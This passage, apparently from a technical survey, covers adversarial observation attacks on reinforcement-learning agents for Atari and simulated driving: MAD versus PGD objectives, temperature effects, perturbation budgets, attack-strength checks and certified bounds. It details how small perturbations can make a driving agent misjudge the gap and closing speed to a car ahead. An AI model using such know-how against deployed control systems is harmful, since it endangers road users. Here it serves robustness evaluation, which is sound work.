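| C | 1.9, 4.0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 | 2.24 | 2.1 |

Observation A swaps the top two Q-values and changes the agent's action. The probabilities swap too, but they were nearly equal, so the KL divergence is tiny:

KL for A = 0.470 × 0.1 − 0.425 × 0.1 ≈ 0.004

Observation B doubles the value of the action the agent was already going to take. That action's probability rises from 0.47 to 0.87, which gives a divergence about a hundred times larger than A's. If only A and B are available, MAD selects B and the agent loses nothing, while PGD with either untargeted loss selects A.

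A less extreme B, which raises the first Q-value by about 0.19 and leaves the others unchanged, would still match A's divergence. B also wouldn't harm an agent that sampled its actions from the softmax. That agent would behave quite differently under B, but only because it would choose its highest-valued action more often.

All three objectives select C when it is available. MAD and PGD tend to agree when the budget allows an observation that gives another action a clearly higher Q-value than the original one. They are most likely to disagree when the top Q-values are close and a perturbation can raise the highest one more easily than the others. A small budget is also enough to change the action when the top Q-values are close, though in some of these states the choice of action hardly affects the return.

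A small enough KL divergence guarantees that the greedy action stays the same. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest clean probabilities, changing the greedy action requires a total variation distance of at least (p₁ − p₂)/2, and therefore a KL divergence of at least (p₁ − p₂)²/2, which is 0.001 in this example. If the maximum divergence over the allowed set were below 0.001, the action could not change, but a gradient search finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so it cannot establish this.

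### Why the temperature matters

The choice between A and B depends on T:

| Temperature | KL for A | KL for B | Total variation for A | Total variation for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 5.07 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.009 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

As the temperature falls, MAD switches from B to A at about 0.033, a third of the gap between the top two Q-values. At T = 0.1 the total variation distance, the quantity in the theorem, is already larger for A, but the KL divergence is still eleven times larger for B. B makes the second action almost impossible, which greatly increases the KL divergence even though that action started with a probability of only 0.27.

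At high temperatures, the softmax is nearly flat, and the divergence is approximately the variance across actions of the changes in Q-values, divided by 2T². MAD therefore searches for the observation that changes the Q-values most unevenly, and the ranking of the actions hardly matters.

At low temperatures, the clean distribution puts almost all its probability on the top action, and MAD's objective turns into the cross-entropy loss. Low temperatures also make the search harder. With a gap of 2 between the top Q-values and T = 0.01, the runner-up has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then vanishes for both cross-entropy and MAD. The margin loss avoids this problem because it uses the Q-values directly.

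Like cross-entropy, MAD depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying them all by ten has the same effect on the softmax as dividing T by ten. A temperature of 1 therefore produces a different attack in each game or driving task. In the earlier roundabout example, the Q-values were 6.1 for braking and 5.9 for holding speed. At T = 1 the softmax splits the probability between these two actions about 55 to 45, so MAD may favor perturbations that make this DQN more confident in braking. An evaluator can reduce this risk by running MAD at several temperatures, some of them well below the typical gap between the top two Q-values, and reporting the lowest return.

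### What published implementations do

Zhang and colleagues' code, *SA DQN*, uses PGD for its Atari agents and refers readers interested in continuous control to separate repositories for PPO and DDPG. It therefore doesn't establish a standard temperature, and researchers who report MAD scores for DQNs have had to adapt the attack themselves.

Qiaoben and colleagues made one of them, for DQNs playing Qbert, Pong, SpaceInvaders and BeamRider. They call two attacks MAD. "Deterministic MAD" is the cross-entropy attack of Huang and colleagues, and "Stochastic MAD" is the KL attack of Zhang and colleagues. The first is closer to what other papers call PGD, but a reader comparing tables could easily mistake it for what they call MAD. The paper gives no softmax temperature, but T = 1 is most likely because a standard softmax function uses that value when called without rescaling.

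Their results are consistent with the problem in the worked example but don't establish it. After ten PGD steps, the BeamRider agent scored 526 under the KL attack and 211 under cross-entropy, while both attacks lowered the Pong agent's score to almost −21. Each score is an average over only five episodes. They also report that a single gradient step on the KL objective made the Pong agent lose badly. Since the gradient at the clean observation is zero, their code must have either moved away from that point first or amplified rounding errors.

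*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* tests DQNs on Atari with both attacks but describes MAD differently. It calls MAD "reward-based" and PGD gradient-based, and cites Zhang and colleagues for MAD. But MAD as they defined it follows a gradient to find perturbations and never uses the reward. The paper's wording may be loose, or its attack may differ from the original.

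The same paper also uses the KL divergence in a defence called A2B, which considers possible true states near the observed one and weights each in proportion to exp(KL(π(s) ‖ π(s_o))), where s_o is the observation the agent received. States at which the agent would have acted very differently get more weight, on the assumption that an attacker wants to cause such differences. The authors acknowledge that the method relies on KL divergence being an accurate measure of attack strength. It is not accurate for Observation B, at least at T = 1. A MAD attack also fits the defence's assumption about the attacker, so a good score against MAD is weaker evidence of robustness to attackers with other aims.

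MAD is also the usual abbreviation for median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. For the readings 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20, the median is 3, the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 17, and the median of those distances is 1. A 2026 reinforcement learning library uses MAD in this sense in a defence, so searching its code for "MAD" doesn't lead to the attack.

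### Later attacks on the whole distribution

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, proposed distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD). They object that earlier attacks compute the gradient from a single sampled or most probable action, which a continuous-control agent can offset by choosing a neighbouring one. This is a fair objection to the PGD version they test, but MAD already compares whole distributions. DAPGD replaces the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. For a finite set of actions it is

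D_B(p, q) = −log Σ_a √( p(a) · q(a) )

This distance also has a zero gradient at the clean observation, so DAPGD starts from a slightly randomised one.

DAPGD, with a budget of 0.1 and up to 100 steps, produced the lowest average reward in all three simulated car-navigation tasks. The agents were trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. In the Circle task, the agent earned 42.1 without an attack, 40.9 under the best PGD run and 33.4 under DAPGD. But TPGD, a variant from image classification that maximises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs, reduced the reward to 33.8. TPGD is the baseline most similar to MAD, and in this task it achieved nearly all of DAPGD's improvement over PGD. DAPGD had a clearer lead in the Button task, where it reduced the reward to 5.4, compared with 6.5 for TPGD.

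Duan and colleagues also tried the KL divergence in their own attack on the Button task and found that the Bhattacharyya distance did more damage at every number of steps. This is puzzling for normal distributions with a fixed covariance, because the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. The two gradients have the same signs, so both attacks would take identical steps from the same start. Either the agents' spread must have varied with the observation or something else must have differed between the runs.

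They did not test DQNs. In the three-action example at T = 1, the Bhattacharyya distance is about 0.001 for observation A and 0.10 for B, so DAPGD would make the same mistake as MAD. As the temperature falls, DAPGD stops making this mistake at a higher temperature than MAD. At T = 0.05, the Bhattacharyya distance is already larger for A (0.43 against 0.06), while the KL divergence is still larger for B. A DQN version of DAPGD might therefore depend less on the temperature, but it would still need a temperature setting.

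Qiaoben and colleagues keep the KL divergence but measure it against the action distribution of a second agent, which they first train to earn as little reward as possible. They then perturb each observation to move the victim's action distribution towards that agent's. Making the victim more confident in a good action no longer improves the attack's objective, and the gradient at the clean observation is generally not zero. This attack reduced the DQN's BeamRider score to 7. The attacker needs enough access to the game to train the second agent, which they trained for a million steps per Atari game, compared with ten million for the DQN.

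## Choosing the perturbation budget and how often to attack

PGD and MAD search the same set of allowed observations, and the budget ε determines its size. The same ε can produce a change too faint to see in one input format and an error of 30 metres in another. Two evaluators who use the same ε can still run attacks of unequal strength, because they may alter different frames or attack a different share of the agent's decisions.

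### What ε means for pixels

Most papers on Atari rescale pixels to the range 0 to 1 and give ε on that scale, as a decimal or a fraction of 255. In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) instead attacked frames before rescaling and gave ε in grey levels. Their ε of 0.1 is a tenth of one grey level, or 1/255 of an ε of 0.1 on rescaled pixels.

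| Budget | On the 0-to-1 scale | Grey levels | Whole levels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 grey levels | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/255 | 0.012 | 3 | 3 |
| 5/255 | 0.020 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 25 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 38.25 | 38 |

An attack can darken an object and brighten the background, changing the contrast between them by twice the budget. A budget of 5/255 therefore allows a change of 10 grey levels, while a budget of 0.15 allows 76, enough to erase any object that differs from its surroundings by less than that.

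These figures assume the ℓ∞ norm. Hussenot and colleagues also used the ℓ2 norm, scaled so that ε = 1 allows a change of one level in every pixel. In an 84 × 84 frame, the attacker could instead change a single pixel by 84 levels and leave the rest unchanged.

### What ε means for a vehicle table

If the simulator scales a feature from ±R to ±1, a change of ε in the network's input changes the feature by εR. The ranges of 100 m and 20 m/s quoted earlier come from an example configuration. By default, Farama's code sets the range along the road to five times the maximum speed, the range for both speeds to twice the maximum speed, and the range across the road to one lane width per lane. Farama's *Kinematics* gives a maximum speed of 40 m/s, and Farama's *Source code for highway_env.road.lane* gives a lane width of 4 m. The default ranges are therefore ±200 m along the road, ±80 m/s for speeds,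 and ±16 m across a four-lane road, or ±12 m in the three-lane highway-fast task.

| ε | Along the road | Across, four lanes | Across, three lanes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 2.4 m | 0.19 m | 0.14 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 0.05 | 10 m | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 4 m/s |
| 0.1 | 20 m | 1.6 m | 1.2 m | 8 m/s |
| 0.15 | 30 m | 2.4 m | 1.8 m | 12 m/s |

Cars in the simulator are 5 m long. A budget of 3/255 can shift a neighbouring car's observed position by about half that length, and a budget of 0.15 by six times that length. The highway tasks reward speeds between 20 and 30 m/s, and at 0.15 an attacker can make an agent driving at 20 m/s observe its own speed as more than 30 m/s.

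The errors in distance and speed also combine. Suppose the car ahead is 30 m away and the agent is closing on it at 5 m/s, which leaves six seconds before a collision. With a budget of 3/255, the attacker can make the table show a gap of 32 m and a closing speed of 4.1 m/s, or about eight seconds. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can make it show 40 m and 1 m/s, or 40 seconds. With a budget of 0.15, the attacker can make it show a car 60 m away that is pulling ahead at 7 m/s.

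With the example ranges, a budget of 0.05 allows errors of up to 5 m in position, both along and across the road, and 1 m/s in speed. Compared with the errors allowed by the default ranges on a four-lane road, the along-road error is half as large, the speed error is a quarter as large, and the sideways error is about six times as large. A report of a driving score therefore needs to include the feature ranges as well as ε.

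### Reasons for choosing a budget

Attackers traditionally keep ε small so that people don't notice the change. A budget of 1/255 is small enough for images, since it is the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold. At 0.1 or 0.15, the change would probably be visible as grain on the flat backgrounds of Atari games. But ε is a poor measure of visibility. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), who introduced the robustness method RAD in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, also trained an attacker that shifts the Atari picture up or down by several pixels. A viewer might overlook such a shift, although it can change pixels at the edge of a bright object by far more than the 38 levels that an ε of 0.15 allows.

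Nobody looks at a vehicle table while the agent drives, so the nearest equivalent to an invisible change is one that a simple check would miss. Belaire and colleagues reason this way about road signs, noting that an altered speed limit may be undetectable but that turning the sign into a stop sign may be easy to spot. Many attacks on vehicle tables would fail this test. A per-step attack at ε = 0.05 can shift a car's reported position 10 m forward at one decision and 10 m back at the next, which adds an apparent 20 m jump in one second to the car's real motion. Comparing each table with the previous one could reveal many such jumps.

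Hussenot and colleagues suggest a more useful test for attacks without a fixed limit, which is whether a person looking at the altered frames could still play as well as before. The equivalent test for driving is whether a careful driver who saw only the altered table would still act safely. The driver in the example above would probably brake a little late at 3/255, and would see no reason to brake at 0.15.

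Sensor error is a better basis for a driving budget. Zhang and colleagues describe the allowed set as states near the true one, such as those within a bounded measurement error. This applies to cars but not to Atari frames, which the emulator produces exactly. However, a single ε sets the relative size of errors in different directions arbitrarily. At ε = 0.05, the attacker can shift a vehicle's observed position by 10 m along a four-lane road but only 0.8 m across it, because the simulator scales the two directions differently. A budget based on sensor error should start from an error in metres and convert it to network units.

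A third approach is to choose the budget at which robust agents begin to fail. For the MAD attack on simulated robots in MuJoCo, Belaire and colleagues used ε = 0.15 because the returns of their robustly trained agents started to change there. A budget chosen this way can reveal differences between agents that would all score near their clean returns under a smaller one. But it depends on which agents the evaluator tested and how strong the attack was, since a weaker attack needs a larger ε to do the same damage. It also can't be assumed to suit other tasks.

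Many papers take their budgets from earlier work. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* cites existing work for its budgets of 0.1 for PGD and 0.15 for MAD, and uses the same two for robots, Atari games and driving. Reusing a budget makes scores comparable only if the inputs have the same scale. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced MAD, gave each robot task its own budget, from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher. A MAD budget of 0.15 is three times theirs for Walker2d and a tenth of theirs for Reacher.

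### When a budget is too large for any agent

None of these reasons sets an upper limit on ε, but the attacker's ability to make different states look identical suggests one. If two true states differ by at most 2ε in every input, the attacker can show the agent the same observation in both. An agent that acts only on the current observation must then choose the same action in both, however good its training.

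On the four-lane road in highway-v0, adjacent lanes are 0.25 apart in network units. With a budget of 0.125 or more, the attacker can make a car in the agent's own lane look the same as a car one lane over by showing both on the line between the lanes. On the three-lane road in highway-fast, the lanes are 0.33 apart and the threshold is about 0.167. With ε = 0.15, the attacker can therefore hide which lane a nearby car is in on highway-v0 but not quite on highway-fast. The same budget lets the attacker make gaps of 10 m and 70 m along the road look the same in both tasks.

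A large enough perturbation budget lets the attack remove information that any driver would need. A low score at such a budget is weak evidence of a flaw in the network, although an agent can still limit its losses, for example by driving slowly and keeping long gaps. Smaller budgets are better for finding agents that react badly to harmless changes.

### Separate budgets for separate features

Instead of using a single ε, an evaluator can give each entry i of a vehicle table its own budget:

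B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝ_i − s_i| ≤ ε_i for every i }

Suppose the attacker may shift a vehicle by 2 m along a four-lane road and 0.3 m across it, and may change its speed by 1 m/s. With the default ranges, the budgets ε_i are 0.01, 0.019 and 0.0125. The PGD code barely changes, since the projection already clips each entry separately. The step size should be proportional to ε_i so that every entry can cross its range in the same number of steps.

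The budget should be zero for the presence flags, which no budget below 1 can switch between 0 and 1, and for every entry in an empty row. It could also be zero for the agent's own position along the road. The simulator clips this absolute position at 1, so it stops changing once the car's coordinate passes 200 m. Beyond that point, an attack that lowers it to 0.95 tests how the network reacts to an input that no longer carries information.

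Hiding a vehicle is a legitimate attack, but it needs a separate test. With four neighbouring vehicles, there are only 15 ways to hide one or more of them, so the evaluator can try them all. After deleting a hidden vehicle's row, the evaluator should move the remaining rows up, as the simulator would.

Even with separate limits, an attack can produce an impossible table. The simulator lists the nearest vehicles first by default, and an attack that moves two cars in opposite directions can break that order. Tables with heading columns store the sine and cosine of each vehicle's angle, whose squares must add up to 1. An attack that changes the sine and cosine independently breaks this rule. To avoid this, the evaluator can let the attack change the angle and then recompute both columns from it. For a car pointing straight along the road, a change of 0.05 in the sine corresponds to about 3 degrees.

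### The whole stack or only the newest frame

An attack on an Atari agent can alter all four stacked frames or only the newest. Hussenot and colleagues object to altering the whole stack because the three older frames are already in the agent's memory, so an attacker who intercepts images between the game and the agent could no longer change them. Their attack takes the gradient with respect to the newest frame alone, while the older frames keep the changes they received earlier.

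Attacking the whole stack can also exceed the budget. Suppose ε is one grey level and a pixel has the value 100. If the code saves the altered stack and attacks it again at the next decision, the pixel can rise by one level each time and reach 104, a change of 4ε, before the frame leaves the stack. To prevent this, the code can keep a clean copy of each frame and clip the altered frame to within ε of it.

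An attacker who can perturb only the newest frame can change 7,056 inputs instead of 28,224. For the linear function used earlier, with an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the most a new perturbation can change the output falls from 1.1 to 0.28. The older frames still contain perturbations, but the attacker chose those to influence earlier decisions.

Restricting the attack to the newest frame doesn't protect an ordinary agent. Hussenot and colleagues attacked Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Space Invaders. Changes of up to 0.1 grey levels in the newest frame cut its score by more than half, and changes of up to 0.2 reduced it to the level of random play. Robustly trained agents, which these experiments didn't include, are more likely to show a difference between attacks on the newest frame and attacks on the whole stack. Attacking the whole stack is the stronger test,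 while attacking only the newest frame is the better model of an intercepted video feed.

They also tried an attack that needs less computation because it computes one fixed pattern in advance and adds it to every frame. This did little harm to Rainbow under the ℓ∞ norm, but ε = 1 under the ℓ2 norm was enough to reduce it to random play. Much of the strength of a small ℓ∞ attack therefore comes from recomputing the perturbation at each decision.

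### Rounding to whole grey levels

An attacker who has to deliver an 8-bit image must round each pixel to a whole grey level. Rounding to the nearest level removes every change smaller than half a level, including the changes of 0.1 and 0.2 levels that damaged Rainbow so much.

At a budget of 1/255, a pixel can only go down by one level, stay the same or go up by one. FGSM changes pixels by whole levels, so rounding doesn't affect its images. PGD with ten steps of ε/10 can leave pixels between levels. If three of the ten steps go the opposite way from the rest, the pixel ends 0.4 levels from its clean value and rounds back to it, but if only two do, it ends 0.6 levels away and rounds to a full level. Rounding can make the attack weaker or stronger than the one PGD found, so evaluators should round the candidate images before choosing the one with the highest loss. They should also round down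 fractional budgets, such as 25.5 or 38.25 levels.

The way an evaluator converts pixel values to whole numbers can also change the size of the perturbation. Farama's code for greyscale driving images drops the part after the decimal point. If an evaluator did the same to attacked frames, a pixel raised from 100 to 100.9 would return to 100, but one lowered to 99.9 would become 99. An attack with a nominal budget of a tenth of a level would then darken many pixels by a whole level, ten times the stated ε. Vehicle tables hold decimal numbers, so they don't have this problem.

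### Attacking every decision or every k-th

The simplest attacker perturbs every observation. Belaire and colleagues instead attacked every second decision in driving and every fifth in Atari to reduce the rate of critical failures, which they consider unhelpful for evaluation. They also shifted the pattern by one step between episodes, so that each step was attacked in some episodes.

Wanting fewer failures is reasonable, because agents that all get the lowest possible score can't be ranked. But the interval between attacks has a large effect on the score. Suppose each attacked decision has an independent 5% chance of causing a crash. In a highway-fast episode with 30 decisions, an agent attacked at every decision survives 21% of the time. The same agent survives 46% of the time if attacked at every second decision, and 74% if attacked at every fifth. In the earlier roundabout example, an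 attack on the car's third decision caused the crash, so an attacker who acts only on even-numbered decisions would miss it.

Lowering ε also avoids a result where every agent fails, and it still tests agents against an attacker who can act at any time. Attacks at intervals instead measure how well an agent recovers from occasional bad observations. They are a useful addition, but the main score should come from attacks on every decision.

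In Atari, the effect of the attack interval also depends on how the attack changes the frame stack. If the attacker alters the whole stack at every fifth decision and the code then restores the clean frames, the agent sees four clean observations between attacks. If the attacker alters only the newest frame and it stays in the stack, it affects four of every five decisions, although the attacker optimised it for only one of them.

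An attacker can choose the moments when a wrong action should do the most harm, instead of attacking at a fixed interval. Belaire and colleagues tested such a strategically timed attack on highway-fast, where every agent scored about 22 without an attack. The agent trained with RADIAL faced six attacks per run, of which 5% changed its action, and its score fell to 4.16. These figures are hard to reconcile. Six attacks with a 5% success rate change 0.3 actions per run on average, so at least 70% of runs should have been unaffected. Those runs alone would keep the average above 15 unless the others had large negative scores. A few well-timed errors might lower the score this much, but the reported success rates need checking.

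### The training radius and the test radius

Many robustness methods train an agent with the aim of keeping its behaviour safe under perturbations within a set budget. An agent trained at 1/255 has not been prepared for an attack at 5/255, so a test at 5/255 may favour an agent trained at that budget even if the two training methods are equally good. A table should give both the training budget and the attack budget for each agent.

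Belaire and colleagues trained with a radius of 3/255, sampling ten states within that radius of each observation. Their test budget of 0.15 for MAD on the robot tasks is almost 13 times the training radius. They report that training at 2/255 or 5/255 made little difference to final performance, possibly because ten random samples rarely come close to the worst observation within the radius, so training barely depends on its size. A method that searches for the worst case during training could be more sensitive to the radius.

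Evaluators can separate the effects of a training method and its radius by training each method at the same radius, or at several radii, and testing every agent at the same budgets.

### Sweeping over budgets

No single budget suits every purpose, so an evaluator should test several. Mohan and colleagues used 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. On highway-v0, their largest budget allows errors of 10 m along the road, 0.8 m across it and 4 m/s in speed. For Atari, a reasonable set is 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 grey levels, with larger budgets if the agents still score well at 8.

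The following invented returns for two agents on highway-fast show what a single budget can hide.

| ε | Shift along the road | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 27 | 23 |
| 0.005 | 1 m | 26 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 2 m | 25 | 22 |
| 0.025 | 5 m | 14 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 10 m | 5 | 18 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.01, A leads B by 3 points, but at 0.025 it trails by 7. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at about 0.0145, or 2.9 m along the road. Testing at only one of these budgets would hide the fact that which one is more robust depends on the budget. A is the better choice for someone whose sensors are accurate to 2 m.

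The area measure that Mohan and colleagues use conveniently reduces each sweep to one number, but that number depends on where the sweep ends and on the agent's clean return. Over the full range, A keeps 59% of its area and B keeps 90%. If the sweep stops at 0.01, A keeps 96% and B keeps 99%, so B still ranks first even though A earned more at every budget in that shorter sweep. The spacing between budgets also affects the result. If straight lines join the points, the result at 0.025 makes up 40% of the area in Mohan and colleagues' sweep, and the result at 0.005 only 10%. Printing the return at every budget, including zero, lets readers see where the agents' returns cross and apply the budget that fits their own sensors.

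## Checking that the attack is strong enough

An agent's average return under an attack is only an upper bound on what it would earn under the strongest attack. If an agent averages 20 points in Pong under PGD, its worst-case average is at most about 20, but could be as low as −21. A weak attack gives a high bound, which makes the agent look robust.

Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent that had no robust training and controlled Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. Its return was 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 under random noise, 4,469 under MAD and 4,589 under an attack on its own value estimate. Robust Sarsa reduced the return to 914. This attack trains a new Q-function for the finished agent and penalises it for reacting sharply to small changes in the action, which gives the attack a more reliable gradient.

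### Steps, restarts and losses

The evaluator should first give PGD more steps and more random restarts until the return stops falling. The step size must not shrink so fast that the extra steps let the attack move no farther. If the return is still falling at the largest number of steps tested, the attack has not converged and the true worst-case return is lower than the measured one.

Zhang and colleagues found that fifty steps of PGD did no more damage than ten to the version of SA-DQN they trained with mathematical bounds on the network's outputs. They report only ten-step results for the version they trained against PGD itself, which scored 21 in Pong and 20,402 in RoadRunner. The longer test was more important for that version because it might have learned to resist only short PGD attacks.

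Small differences between runs can be due to chance. The RoadRunner score has a standard deviation of 7,551 over 50 episodes, so the standard error of its mean is about 1,070. The mean of a second 50-episode run would have to differ by roughly 3,000 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

More steps can't correct a badly chosen loss. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked DQNs trained with RADIAL, using a budget ε of 3/255 and 30 steps of size ε/10. The last row of the table shows their own attack, PA-AD, which plans ahead.

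| Attack | RoadRunner | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,102 | 1,060 |
| Random noise | 23,766 | 1,011 |
| PGD against the greedy action | 9,808 | 801 |
| The same with momentum | 35,598 | 460 |
| PGD towards the lowest-Q action | 39,866 | 842 |
| MAD | 18,994 | 1,023 |
| PA-AD | 1,366 | 397 |

Momentum made the attack much weaker in RoadRunner but stronger in BankHeist. An evaluator who had chosen either version in advance would have overestimated the robustness of one of the agents. Running the attack with several losses and reporting the lowest return is safer. Since the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low, the evaluator should pick the strongest attack on one set of episodes and measure the return on another.

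The number of steps may also have mattered in RoadRunner. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RADIAL, reports a score of 39,560 for its agent under ten-step PGD at the same budget, four times the score in the table. However, that agent's clean return was also higher, at 44,495, so the two teams may not have tested the same network.

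### Random noise and FGSM as minimum standards

A gradient attack should lower the agent's return more than random noise that adds or subtracts the full ε at every pixel. In the RoadRunner column, the attack towards the lowest-Q action and the momentum attack both fail this test. The agent's return under each is at least 11,800 points higher than under noise, while the standard errors are only about 1,000. The first attack may have failed because no allowed observation could make the agent choose the lowest-Q action, but the failure of the momentum attack is harder to explain.

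MAD can be no stronger than random noise, even against an ordinary DQN. In Boxing, with a budget of 0.001, Sun and colleagues measured a return of 96 without an attack, 95 under noise and 95 under ten-step MAD. FGSM reduced it to 53 with a single step. MAD did less damage than FGSM in all seven games where they tested ordinary DQNs. They ran MAD on the softmax of the Q-values, so some of its perturbations may have made the agents more confident in their original actions. A poorly chosen step size or noise level could also weaken the attack. A MAD score for a DQN therefore means little without the score under random noise for comparison.

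PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, because the observation that FGSM finds lies inside PGD's allowed set. The driving library in which FGSM did more damage than PGD fails this check. The evaluator should compare the two attacks' loss and share of changed actions before comparing the return, since a changed action can happen to help the agent. If one of PGD's restarts begins at FGSM's observation and PGD keeps the highest-loss observation it finds, its loss will be at least as high as FGSM's.

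A larger attack budget should not raise the agent's return. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes did raise it, and took this as a sign that untargeted PGD is weak. In Freeway, their agent scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 under an attack with a budget of 3/255. A rise that small could be due to chance, but a large one would deserve investigation.

### Flat and masked gradients

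Robust training tries to limit how much the Q-values change within the perturbation budget, so a robust network should have small gradients. Small gradients don't stop PGD, because it uses only their signs. The attack stalls when the gradient is exactly zero, for example because every unit in one layer is switched off near the clean observation. With a cross-entropy loss, the gradient also rounds to zero if the greedy action's Q-value exceeds all the others by more than about 100. Atari training usually clips rewards to between −1 and 1, which keeps this gap well below 100, but an agent trained on raw scores could reach it.

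A network masks its gradients when they are zero or misleading even though a harmful observation exists within the budget. The agent's return under attack then looks the same as a robust agent's. To tell the two agents apart, the evaluator can record how many gradient entries are zero, whether the loss rises during the attack, and whether noise or a much larger budget changes actions that PGD could not change.

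An A3C agent that Oikarinen and colleagues trained without any defence did suspiciously well against PGD in Pong. It scored a perfect 21 at 1/255 and 3/255, then −17.9 at 5/255, while an ordinary DQN scored −21 at 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the A3C network's max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small area, and its more random training made it resistant. Both explanations are plausible, but pooling could also make the gradient less useful to the attack.

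When gradients fail, the evaluator can compute the perturbation on a different network and transfer it. For RADIAL, the natural choice is the ordinary DQN that its training started from. If the transferred perturbation does more harm than the white-box attack, the white-box attack has failed.

If it does less harm, that shows little, because transferred attacks are usually weaker. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, report that white-box FGSM reduced a Pong DQN to −20.3, while FGSM computed on another network left it at 18.4. In Chopper Command the scores were 401 and 2,015. (In their Qbert and Space Invaders tables, the white-box and transferred FGSM scores are identical to the second decimal, which is probably a copying error.)

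### What a certificate proves

Certificates bound the worst case. The evaluator calculates limits that no allowed observation can push the Q-values past, rather than searching for a harmful observation. Interval bound propagation, which Oikarinen and colleagues used in training, starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the Q-values.

The three linear Q-functions from the PGD example show how this works. With the clean observation at (0.5, 0.5) and a budget of 0.3, the ranges are:

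| Action | Clean Q-value | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.10 | 3.90 |
| B | 1.25 | 0.35 | 2.15 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.00 | 2.40 |

Both B and C can exceed A's lowest value, so the intervals can't rule out either action. C becomes the greedy action at (0.8, 0.2), but B never does, because it trails A by at least 1.15 at every allowed observation. The intervals don't show this because A's lowest value and B's highest occur at different observations. With a budget of 0.2, A can't fall below 2.4 and the others can't rise above 2.0, so A is certified to remain the greedy action.

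The action certification rate is the share of steps in an episode at which such bounds prove that no allowed perturbation can change the greedy action. Zhang and colleagues reported it alongside returns under attack. An uncertified step may still be safe, because the bounds can be loose, and in a deep network they get looser with each layer unless training keeps them tight. The SA-DQN agents trained against PGD had a rate of zero in all four games, so the bounds are not evidence for or against their high scores under attack.

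If every step of an episode is certified and the game is deterministic, the attack can't change any of the agent's actions, so the return stays the same. At a certification rate of 98%, an episode of 1,000 decisions has 20 steps at which the action might change. The rate doesn't show whether those changes matter, or what happens in the states the agent would reach after the first changed action.

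### The greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues designed the greedy worst-case reward to estimate the return itself. It constructs no perturbations. At each step the evaluator does the following:

```
1  compute the lowest and highest possible Q-value of every action
2  G ← actions whose highest value reaches the largest of the lowest values
3  take the action in G with the lowest clean Q-value
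4  add the reward and move to the next state
```

This needs only one pass through the episode, but the result can be too low if G contains actions that no real perturbation could trigger, or too high if the action with the lowest current Q-value isn't part of the most harmful sequence.

The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest total found by trying every action in G at every step, which removes the second error. In a deterministic game, it is a true lower bound on the return. Computing it is rarely practical, since two possible actions at each of 80 steps already give about 10²⁴ sequences.

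The paper compared these measures on the first 80 steps of Freeway by checking whether a RADIAL agent scored its first point. At three of the five budgets, the greedy and absolute measures agreed in every episode. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy measure overestimated the worst-case score in the remaining three. The certification rate followed the absolute measure less closely because it counts every step equally, whereas one changed action early in a crossing can put the chicken on a completely different path.

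This is a small test of one agent in one game. Both reward measures also rely on the same bounds, so their agreement doesn't show that a real attack could do as much damage.

The main results of Oikarinen and colleagues, at a budget of 1/255, show more directly that certification and return do not always go together. "Alternative loss" refers to a second version of RADIAL that they tried.

| Agent and game | Clean return | Under PGD | Greedy worst case | Certified steps |
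|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| RADIAL with alternative loss, Pong | 9.9 | 13.7 | 2.45 | 95.0% |
| RADIAL, Freeway | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 | 99.8% |
| RADIAL with alternative loss, Freeway | 21.75 | 21.75 | 21.75 | 100% |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |

In Freeway, the agent with every step certified has a return one third lower than the agent with 99.8% of steps certified, because it consistently chooses worse actions. In Pong, the agent with the lower certification rate has the higher return under every measure. Its uncertified steps are probably ones where the actions have similar values, which RADIAL's main loss is designed not to penalize.

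The gap between the greedy worst case and the score under PGD is widest for SA-DQN in RoadRunner. The greedy worst case of 0 may reflect loose bounds at the 40% of steps without a certificate, while the PGD score may reflect a weak attack. Sun and colleagues narrowed the gap slightly with PA-AD, which reduced an SA-DQN agent's score to 38,652 at the same budget.

### Attackers that plan

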